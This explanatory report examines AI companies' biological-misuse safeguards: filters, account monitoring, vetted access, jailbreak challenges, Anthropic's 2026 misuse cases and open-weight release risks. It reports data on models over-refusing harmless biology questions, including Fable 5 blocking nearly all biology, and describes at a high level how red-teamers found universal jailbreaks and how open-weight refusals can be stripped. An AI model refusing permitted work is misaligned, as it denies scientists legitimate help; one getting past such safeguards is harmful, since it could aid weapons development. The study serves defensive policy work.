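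The research group FAR.AI tested ChatGPT Agent for 40 hours and found three ways to get past some of its layers of safeguards, but not all of them. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning, so a failure of that monitoring could undermine the other layers. Even so, FAR.AI thought ChatGPT Agent resisted misuse better than other models it had tested similarly.

Account monitoring looks for misuse over a longer period. It doesn't have to finish within seconds, so companies can use slower, more accurate software and have people review what it finds. OpenAI bans users who seek help with a biological weapon, tries to stop them from returning under new accounts, and may inform the police in extreme cases. The company tested this process on two days of its expert testers' conversations, and its staff reviewed and banned every tester who had been active.

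That was an easy test, because the testers were trying hard to get dangerous answers. Someone who asked a few questions a month, or divided them among several companies, would leave much less evidence. Monitoring may also identify a user only after the model has answered, so it works best when the user's project takes long enough for the company to step in.

Vetted access is for people with legitimate questions that these safeguards would otherwise block. Under the programme OpenAI planned in 2025, approved users in fields such as biodefence would get detailed answers about dual-use research, but the model would still refuse to help with weapons. Anthropic relaxes some filters for organisations after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules, and keeps monitoring them afterwards. An attacker could still get access through a dishonest employee or a stolen password,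 so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials.

These safeguards work only if the company keeps the model's weights secret, because a thief could run a stolen copy without filters or monitoring. Anthropic's stronger standard therefore includes more than 100 security controls. One limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The weights are large files, so this limit gives the company more time to notice someone copying them.

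### A million biology questions

Malicious questions are so rare that even an accurate filter mostly blocks honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ask a million biology questions and 10 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious questions and wrongly blocks 1% of the honest ones will block 9 or 10 malicious questions and about 10,000 honest ones, so only about one blocked question in a thousand is malicious.

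At five minutes each, reviewing all the flagged questions would take a person more than 800 hours. The company could instead send them to a second filter of the same accuracy. If the two filters' errors were independent, about 9 malicious and 100 honest questions would still be flagged. In practice, the second filter would misclassify many of the same questions as the first, so the improvement would be smaller.

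Published accuracy figures can be misleading. When OpenAI tested its slower filter, 64.7% of the text it flagged was dangerous, but the test set contained far more dangerous text than ordinary conversations do. In everyday use, most of the filter's alarms would probably be false, even if it distinguished dangerous text from harmless text as well as it did in the test.

The example treats each question separately, but an attacker would need answers to many. If one person asked 20 malicious questions and the filter had an independent 5% chance of missing each, the probability that at least half would get through is less than one in ten million. A universal jailbreak, which is a method that reliably gets every question past the filter, removes this protection because the filter's mistakes are no longer independent. Both companies therefore concentrate on preventing universal jailbreaks.

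Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag, but they don't prove bad intent. The same hypothetical filter would flag an honest biologist about five times in 500 questions.

### What biologists lose

Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, measured how often models answer risky requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. They put 398 risky requests and 144 harmless questions to 52 models, ten times each. These are some of the results from the first round:

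| Model | Risky requests refused | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | about 98–100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | about 98–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | about 98–100% |

The models that refused risky requests most often also refused harmless questions most often. Unnecessary refusals are probably less common in ordinary use than the table suggests, because 10 of the 24 harmless themes were deliberately close to dangerous subjects, and the two strictest models' unnecessary refusals were concentrated there. A low score on risky requests can reflect a company's policy rather than a faulty filter. Of the 398 requests, 149 concerned research that Marshall and colleagues think verified scientists should be able to discuss, and some companies may choose to let everyone discuss it.

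The stronger safeguards appear to have made a large difference. In the same study, Claude Opus 4, which had them, refused just over 90% of the risky requests, while Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released without them, refused 28.1%.

Stricter safeguards do not always lead a model to refuse many more harmless questions. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless questions it answered hardly changed. GPT-5.5's refusals of risky requests fell from 67.2% to 52.3%, although OpenAI treats it as having High capability. Even the four strictest models had a serious gap, because a single theme, which Marshall and colleagues did not name for safety reasons, accounted for more than 40% of the risky requests that each of them answered.

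Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, found higher refusal rates on another set of legitimate biology questions. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of them and Sonnet 4.6 refused 32.0%, while Gemini 3.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini refused none. The questions came from a benchmark for unnecessary refusals, so a working biologist might see fewer refusals. Neither study measured delayed experiments or abandoned projects, which would better show how much refusals hinder science.

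Anthropic accepted a much larger trade-off when it launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions at first. The system passed them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so users still got an answer. This let Anthropic release Fable 5 for other purposes without spending weeks or months on a more precise filter.

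In August, Anthropic retrained the filter using more detailed rules about harmless uses. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced switches to Opus 5 by about 85%, mainly helping students, medical staff and people with everyday health questions. But Fable 5 still didn't answer questions about virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

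### How well the safeguards hold

Skilled people with enough time can still get past the safeguards on hosted models, but doing so has become harder. In a public challenge, Anthropic asked participants to get a model protected by an early version of its filters to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four managed all eight. Those four needed about 50 hours on average, and none took less than 33. In an earlier test, 405 invited participants spent more than 3,000 hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak that gave answers as detailed as an unprotected model's.

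The answers that participants extracted in the public challenge were often incomplete. Across the eight questions, these answers scored about 70% of the marks that an unrestricted model's did, although they scored slightly higher on one question. Participants usually moved on once they had passed a question, so someone more persistent might have extracted more. Anthropic also warns that the filters on its products are smaller than those in the challenge and designed to flag fewer harmless questions, which may make them easier to get past.

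Before launching ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had 16 experts with relevant PhDs look for failures. They made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded the company's internal limits for biological risk. OpenAI fixed the problems or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed those too. Unlike an ordinary attacker, the institute had inside information about the filters.

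The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reported that it had found ways past the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some newer systems took much longer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that safeguards had become harder to get past but still sometimes failed. Howe and colleagues found that attackers had the advantage at the model sizes they tested, but their results suggested that defenders might gain it with larger models.

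OpenAI also tested whether people with no background in biology could get useful help from ChatGPT Agent with its safeguards in place. Participants took two hour-long written quizzes, one with ChatGPT Agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. On one subject, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT Agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with it and 37.8% without it. These results are evidence against a large benefit. But nobody used a version without safeguards, so the study can't show whether the safeguards or the model's limited ability kept the scores down.

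A company must learn of a failure before it can repair a hosted model. Anthropic therefore offers up to $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* describes an early case in which a researcher received $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that the company then fixed.

Engineers can repair the filter by having a language model generate many variations of the reported method and training the filter to recognise them. This works better against similar methods than against new ones. Anthropic expects simple adjustments to take one to ten days, but a fundamental flaw could take weeks or months to fix. A company can repair only the failures it knows about. If an attacker keeps a successful method secret, account monitoring may be the only remaining safeguard that can reveal it.

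### From precaution to pause

Both companies have kept the safeguards and extended them to later models. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 as for ChatGPT Agent. It later applied the High classification to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first model in its Instant series to receive it.

Anthropic now distinguishes help with existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with new kinds (CB-2). It treats Claude Opus 5 as having reached only the CB-1 threshold, and treated Opus 5.5 as having reached it too. In November 2026, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold either.

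Anthropic has become more definite about the danger. In 2025, it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, but in August 2026 it wrote that its assessments showed Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. Without hands-on trials of 2026 models, the evidence is still indirect.

Anthropic has changed the wording of the CB-2 threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the old version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. The new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new threshold looks harder to meet, since a model could help such a team a great deal without replacing its specialists. This matters for a model like Mythos 5, which Anthropic placed below the threshold despite its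 concern about well-resourced attackers.

Access to the most capable models is also more limited. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the company provides Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, and that life scientists can apply to use its advanced abilities through a verification programme.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development. The pause is separate from a delay in training the company's next model, which Lotz (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether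 people can misuse AI to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them.

The company had chosen to release Fable 5 behind a very broad filter and refine the filter afterwards. A pause delays access for everyone, including people who never ask about biology, but it protects against public misuse of an unreleased model even if the filters don't work. It doesn't affect models that are already available or other companies' models. When Marshall and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 in July, at least one of the four answered about 60% of the risky requests, and the share would have been the same without Claude.

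One company's filters can therefore be only part of the protection. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report that recommends nine measures, including controls on the materials needed for a weapon and better detection of misuse. RAND also wants to limit access to the biological data most useful to an attacker. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, suggests levels of access so that legitimate scientists can still use such data, but Owens notes that restricting public data could slow research.

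### Why the rules for persuasion differ

AI companies have no comparable agreement about persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An earlier version also covered persuasion, but OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework in April 2025 and now relies on other measures, such as restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of influence operations. The stronger standard that Anthropic adopted in 2025 doesn't cover persuasion either.

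Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also includes harmful manipulation among the four main risks that companies must assess if they sign the code's safety chapter, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

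These rules require companies to assess the risk, but they don't explain how to filter it. In biology, specialists can list the kinds of practical information an attacker would need, and a filter can detect that information whatever the user's purpose. Persuasive falsehoods have no such recognisable content. A journalist, a student and a propagandist might all ask for a confident article arguing that a government had wasted money on a vaccine programme. To detect whether the article was false, a filter would have to check it against facts that may be disputed or only a few hours old.

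A model can mislead with true statements, as the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues showed, so checking every fact wouldn't be enough. Models also seem to persuade people largely by giving many facts and reasons. Good explanations do the same, so a filter that blocked persuasive features would block much of what people want from a chatbot.

Models can still refuse openly harmful requests. When OpenAI tried known methods of getting ChatGPT Agent to produce abuse, hate or disinformation, the model responded safely 99.6% of the time. A propagandist who asks for an ordinary opinion piece gives the model much less reason to refuse, and can often switch to a less capable model without losing much persuasive power. Someone trying to build a biological weapon may need the most capable model available, so strict filters on a few leading products can do more to prevent that kind of misuse.

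Account monitoring is better suited to influence operations than filtering is. A single article may look like ordinary argument, but a group of accounts publishing it under dozens of invented names is evidence of deception that a filter could not find in the text.

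## The biology accounts Anthropic reported blocking in 2026

Account monitoring has also detected biological research that Anthropic's filters let through. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, covers misuse ranging from hacking to dating scams, including five cases in which scientists used Claude for research on pathogens and toxins that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence of this kind from its own platform.

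Anthropic established that the users had bypassed its restrictions on where people can use Claude and tried to obscure the purpose of their work. It also concluded that they were working scientists. It did not establish that any of them meant harm, and wrote that it was not claiming they did. It withheld the names of institutions and countries because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could endanger them.

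| Research | Help from Claude | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen research planned at a military institute | None with the original grant application; later, editing of material about the research | Blocked the grant application |
| Pathogen research by one scientist over several weeks | Planning, data analysis and editing, all by Anthropic's weakest models | Blocked this kind of work on stronger models |
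| Pathogen research at a laboratory with state links | A complete draft of a grant application | Did not block it |
| Toxin research with a stated medical aim | Building a database and design software | Blocked little of the work |
| Toxin and virus research for a national programme | Research support and progress reports | Blocked little of the work |

Anthropic closed the accounts after Claude had already helped with most of this research, though news stories such as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, generally described the misuse as blocked. One scientist relied on weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 4, which lacked Anthropic's stronger safeguards.

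Closing accounts also had a limited effect. The military institute's request was linked to a service with dozens of life scientists as customers, and the service's operator regained access within days of the bans.

Anthropic banned the two toxin researchers for using Claude from places where it isn't available, so the bans don't show that Anthropic judged their research to be dangerous.

### Why the questions don't reveal the purpose

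Vaccine developers and weapon developers may both need to know what makes a pathogen harmful. The laboratory with state links wanted funding to study how to weaken a pathogen. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plans. Anthropic points out that the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the properties that make the pathogen harmful. A filter strict enough to block such an application would also block a good deal of medical research.

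Even an honest explanation from the scientist might not reveal whether the research is for weapons. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. Ken Alibek, a senior official who defected in 1992, described scientists who learned the real purpose only after they were promoted. The relevant intent may therefore be that of the people directing a programme, who never talk to the chatbot.

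Anthropic also argues that openly malicious requests usually come from unsophisticated users, because skilled ones hide their aims. This is plausible, but it means an innocent-looking conversation doesn't prove that a user is harmless. Suspicion then has to rest on behaviour that is more common among weapons developers than among other scientists.

Getting round the regional restrictions is weak evidence by that standard, because everyone who uses Claude from a country where it isn't available has to do it, including people working on ordinary medicines. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told the physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that secrecy can indicate a weapons programme, but that scientists may simply want the most powerful tools for their research and careers.

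The scientist working for a national programme told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in its progress reports. This was somewhat more telling, because most scientists have little reason to do that, although a government might also want secrecy for a defensive or commercial project.

Military involvement is also ambiguous. Koblentz noted that the US military sponsors research on infectious diseases that could threaten its troops. Gounder adds that up to $2 billion could move from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, to the Pentagon under a new agreement on biodefence and pandemics.

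Scientists with good intentions can also have accidents. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that policymakers have focused too much on deliberate misuse. AI is likely to lead more people to attempt ambitious experiments, including hobbyists and researchers in poorly funded laboratories, whose intentions are benign or unclear. The scientists in Anthropic's cases generally had institutional support, but their work could still go wrong. The risk of an accident depends more on the laboratory's safety than on the researcher's motives, and a chatbot company can't easily judge either.

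### What the accounts revealed

Anthropic's filter, which assesses the text of a conversation, worked as intended when it blocked the grant application from the military institute. The combination of subject and institution worried staff, who can compare everything an account has done, so they investigated further and found the service and its customers. Material they found after the bans suggested that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

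The scientist who used Claude for several weeks exchanged thousands of messages with it. Many of them could have passed for routine data analysis, but together they showed a plan for a series of experiments, still at a very early stage. Labels on the data also suggested that the research group had physical samples of the pathogen.

The vague progress reports are another example. A request to leave a name out of a document is harmless by itself and matters only in light of the account's other work.

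Anthropic concluded that a filter can't both allow the beneficial uses of such technical work and block the harmful ones. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users, backed by checks on accounts and institutions. It also has to keep conversations long enough to investigate them, which customers with confidential work may not want.

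However, vetting might not have screened out the people in these five cases, because it checks whether someone is a genuine scientist, and they apparently were. The one who worked with Claude for weeks did so in what Anthropic called a credible institutional context. Many of Biopreparat's researchers would presumably have passed a check of their qualifications too.

Koblentz would look at a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding and any evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. A company can investigate some of this, but governments are much better placed to know about a secret programme. Anthropic, however, can see unpublished research plans that governments can't, so there is a good argument for the two to share evidence.

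### Did Anthropic overstate the threat?

Anthropic called the cases evidence of research with possible military uses, linked to states that concern the company and carried out by people who routinely get around its controls. It said they were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

Koblentz told Gounder that it was impossible to determine whether the research was connected to a state weapons programme, and that treating the cases as evidence of a secret one would be a leap. He added that all the pathogens involved are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Another expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking the same help as their American and European counterparts.

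In a separate review of 30 days of activity associated with "adversarial state institutions", Anthropic found roughly 35 research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and said that some had notable potential for misuse but, as Gounder notes, did not say how many. The figure is therefore not a count of suspected weapons projects. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story by McPhillips, went further than the evidence by reporting about 35 efforts with potentially concerning activity. The figure is also weak evidence about Claude's users in general, because the review covered only institutions that Anthropic already considered adversarial.

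McPhillips also quotes Anthropic's statement that "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." Anthropic wrote this about hacking, and the biology cases don't support it, because the users were trained scientists.

Anthropic probably contributed to the confusion by describing the scientists in a document about "threat actors", alongside spyware vendors and fraudsters, while declining to accuse them of anything. Outsiders can't check the company's judgement because it withheld most identifying details. The Associated Press noted that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. That is a reason to want an independent body to examine the evidence, though it doesn't show that Anthropic exaggerated.

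In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering research, rejects the idea that AI will invent a virus capable of ending civilisation. But he also thinks that biologists who dismiss the danger, such as Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, encourage complacency. He argues that AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses, but can't create entirely new ones or remove the need for laboratory supplies. He therefore concludes that the best defence is the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

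Kaelber expects stronger chatbot safeguards to achieve less in biology than in cybersecurity, because he thinks specialised design tools matter more in biology. If he is right, monitoring Claude would miss much of the relevant work. But one of the toxin researchers used Claude to build specialised design software, so a chatbot company may sometimes see such a tool while a scientist is still developing it.

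### Voluntary blocking and gaps in US rules

Gounder emphasises that no US law required Anthropic to build its biology filter or publish what it found. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised the company for doing both. But he called it a more serious problem that no US policy required developers to have their models evaluated for biological risks to national security. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that AI companies and federal officials were relying on voluntary consultations at the time. Inglesby told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for such risks.

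Politicians and former officials raised the same concern. Representative Greg Casar, quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, objected to relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily and called for a ban on catastrophic uses of AI. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, argues for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

If using AI to make biological weapons were banned, someone would still have to decide which research the ban covered. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that companies were making such value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". An official reviewer would have more legitimacy, but would have the same difficulty working out what a scientist intended.

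A legal duty to use filters might have changed little in these five cases, because Anthropic already used them. It could matter more at companies with weaker safeguards. Gounder points out that when Claude refused to help with the military institute's application, the request went to another company's model. Anthropic did not name that model or say whether it answered.

Gounder also sees gaps in US rules outside AI, including those on risky pathogen research and on screening orders for synthetic DNA. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, notes that US screening rules cover federally funded research but do not bind every DNA supplier. A supplier can check what a customer orders regardless of what the customer has told a chatbot, which gives screening an advantage over reading conversations. But American rules on laboratory research would have had little direct effect on these scientists,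 who were apparently working in other countries. Rules for American AI companies would at least have applied to the model they were using.

### Trained scientists instead of novices

Most hands-on trials have studied novices, and Anthropic designed its filters mainly to keep novices from recreating known weapons. The scientists in these cases had professional training, and some apparently had suitable laboratories or samples. A lack of practical skill probably held back many novices in the eight-week trial, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for these scientists.

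The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that some experts worry more about chatbots spreading biological knowledge to more people, while others worry more about specialised tools increasing what sophisticated groups can achieve. In a survey of more than 100 national security experts that Bettelheim and Owens describe, 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. They thought the main danger was that AI makes it easier for less-skilled people and states to start.

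Anthropic's cases show that some trained scientists want a model's help enough to break the company's rules to get it. They don't show whether trained scientists are more dangerous than novices, because the company selected its most notable examples and its 30-day review covered only state institutions. A novice who asked a few alarming questions and got refusals would probably not appear in either.

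The cases provide much less evidence about how far Claude advanced the research, because nobody knows what the scientists would have achieved without it. Anthropic described the help its weakest models gave over several weeks as mainly clerical, although that help included suggesting and designing studies. Opus 5 may have saved its user days of writing an application, but a scientist qualified to run the project could presumably have written it unaided, and the time saved wouldn't necessarily make the experiments faster.

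Anthropic says its 2025 tests clearly showed that models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 fell well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It does not give that assurance about its current models. To measure how much a model helps, researchers could randomly assign working scientists to do harmless projects with or without one, and compare their progress in the laboratory over several months.

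## What changes when a model's weights are public

Anthropic could close the scientists' accounts because it runs Claude on its own computers. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't cut off users this way. NTIA, a US government agency, points out that such a developer also can't see what users do or take the weights back.

Developers can't reliably repair an open-weight model either. They can publish a corrected version, but an attacker would simply keep the old one.

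Users can also alter the model so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that one skilled group is enough, because it can share the altered copy with people who lack the skill to make it. Other users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident when they adapt a model to their own work. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which limits who can run or alter them.

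The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its own models' weights. They recommend judging an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced group could get it to do after altering it. By that standard, a model could be too dangerous to publish even if it would be acceptable behind a company's filters.

### Beam and Kimi K3

The American company Reflection AI had to make this kind of judgement about Beam, its first open-weight model, which has 501 billion parameters. It published the weights on 16 October 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, VentureBeat).

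Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses how much risk Beam adds beyond that of models already available. Its evidence on biological weapons includes a planning exercise that compared Beam with Kimi K3, which was also new and came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American government evaluation, reports that Kimi K3 was released on 16 July 2026 and that its weights were due by 27 July.

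None of the 20 participants had a scientific or technical education or had studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus that scientists had already recreated and described, and they could use only the model they were given.

An expert then checked each plan against 14 pass-or-fail criteria, weighted by importance. The criteria determined 80% of the final score, and the other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages.

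| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

The gap between the averages comes almost entirely from one person, who earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1. Only three of the 20 participants scored anything, two in one group and one in the other, which is the most even split possible.

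Reflection AI acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant but calls it evidence of a slight safety advantage for Beam. It also says that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, that the exercise did not measure practical skill or access to materials, and that results for one virus may not apply to other threats. The company treated the trial as one of several pieces of evidence and says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

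However, it also concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, which the trial can't show because it had no comparison group working without a model. Ten people per model are also too few to rule out occasional successes, and a single success could be catastrophic. If one novice in ten could write a strong plan with Beam, a group of ten would still include none of them about 35% of the time. The score of 56 may have been a fluke, or it may show what an unusually able novice can get from a model that is already public.

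The low scores are also hard to interpret because a participant could score zero whether the model refused to help or helped badly. The difference matters for an open-weight model, since an attacker could remove the refusals but would find it much harder to add an ability the model lacks.

Reflection AI's other tests, which give a better comparison with rival models, suggest that Beam is fairly typical of strong open-weight models in biology. On questions about practical work with human pathogens, Beam came first among 13 open-weight models with 61%, but the top five were within a point of each other. On the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, it scored 52%, compared with 50.5% for Kimi K3 and 21.1% for human experts. Kimi K3 did better on advanced research problems, scoring 47.9% to Beam's 37.9%.

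Beam refused 64.6% of the risky requests in the BioTIER test, while ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or fewer. These refusals should make Beam harder for ordinary users to misuse, but they offer little protection against anyone able to alter the model.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which means that it found no material increase in danger relative to comparable open-weight models.

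### When each release becomes the next baseline

The argument for judging Beam by what it adds to Kimi K3 is that Kimi K3 was already public and nobody could withdraw it. If Beam gives an attacker nothing that Kimi K3 doesn't, keeping Beam private would deprive honest users of it without stopping the attacker.

Companies with hosted models use similar reasoning. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic and OpenAI, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a company might weaken its safeguards after a competitor released a similar model with weaker ones. OpenAI says it would do this only if the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully increase, and would still keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

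This argument is weak because it doesn't address whether the existing model was safe enough to publish. If Beam is acceptable because Kimi K3 is public, the next model can be acceptable because Beam is public, even if each is slightly more dangerous than the last. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open-weight release with the previous one as "bad risk management policy".

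Small trials make the problem worse because they can miss even large increases. Suppose each of five successive models doubled the share of novices who could write a workable plan, raising it from 1% to 32%. A trial with ten people per model would have only about a 4% chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the last step, from 16% to 32%, and even less chance at the earlier ones. Every developer could therefore truthfully report no significant increase over the previous model, despite the large overall rise.

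The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that a moving baseline may allow "risk creep". A fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's comparison with the tools of 2023, avoids this, but the Forum notes that it could put a careful developer at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that companies did not consistently specify which kind of baseline they use, and recommends that they do so.

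A new model can also add risk without being more capable than its rivals. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone. Lower running costs can add risk too. Reflection AI says Beam needs a quarter to a third of the computing power that many similar models use, so more people may be able to afford it, including some who want to misuse it.

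The marginal-risk argument is a good reason to take similar models into account when assessing Beam, but not to stop measuring the total risk. The trial could have measured both the total risk and the risk Beam adds if it had enough people in each group and included a third group with only internet access.

### Removing the knowledge before training

Someone who alters a model may be able to recover dangerous knowledge that it refuses to share, unless the developer removed the relevant text from the data before training. Removing that text is probably the most promising defence for open-weight models, because it continues to work after the developer has lost control of the model.

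O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A simple program flagged documents that contained suspicious terms. In the strictest version, the researchers removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents flagged in the final stage and kept the harmless ones. It used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

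The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the ordinary ones, and on one version of the test they did no better than guessing. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then trained the models further on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text to see whether the knowledge would return. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this training as models whose safeguards had been added after the original training.

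A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well. This could be a problem for models that can search the web, although a person could use the same search engine without the model. An additional safeguard made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. The researchers also trained models on false information about biology, which often raised their test scores instead of lowering them.

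These models were much smaller than Beam. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives some reason to think that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models of that size are too weak for tests of dangerous abilities, so they filtered out medical knowledge instead.

Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases from training documents instead of removing whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. But Beam has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested, so the trend may not hold at that size.

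Filtering also removes knowledge that honest users want, such as the virology a vaccine researcher needs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a hosted model could let trusted users connect it to a restricted database of the missing material. An open-weight developer can't control access this way once the model is public.

Filtering training data worked less well for Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later gave it a modest ability to analyse such viruses by training it further. The filtering gave only limited protection because the missing data was available elsewhere.

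Filtering training data seems to work less well against hacking. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five sixths of the improvement, probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming ability, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. Biological weapons work may depend more on specialised facts that a developer can remove, but a model's general scientific reasoning would remain.

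Reflection AI filtered Beam's training text mainly to remove duplicates, sexual content and personal data. It says it will add filters for individual kinds of harm in future training. Beam therefore seems to rely mostly on trained refusals to avoid helping with biological weapons.

### Six to twelve months

Safeguards on hosted models protect against a dangerous ability only until an open-weight model has it too. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put the lag between hosted and open-weight models at six to twelve months, citing analyses from 2024.

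The gap on biology questions may now be near the lower end of that range. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 57.4% on the Virology Capabilities Test. By the time of the Beam report, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had scored 56.4% on the text-only questions, which would make the lag about seven months at most. The comparison is rough because Mythos Preview took an earlier version that included questions with images. Experts scored about the same on both versions, roughly 22% and 21%, but the image questions may be harder for models. Similar scores on a written test also don't show that the models would be equally useful over a long project.

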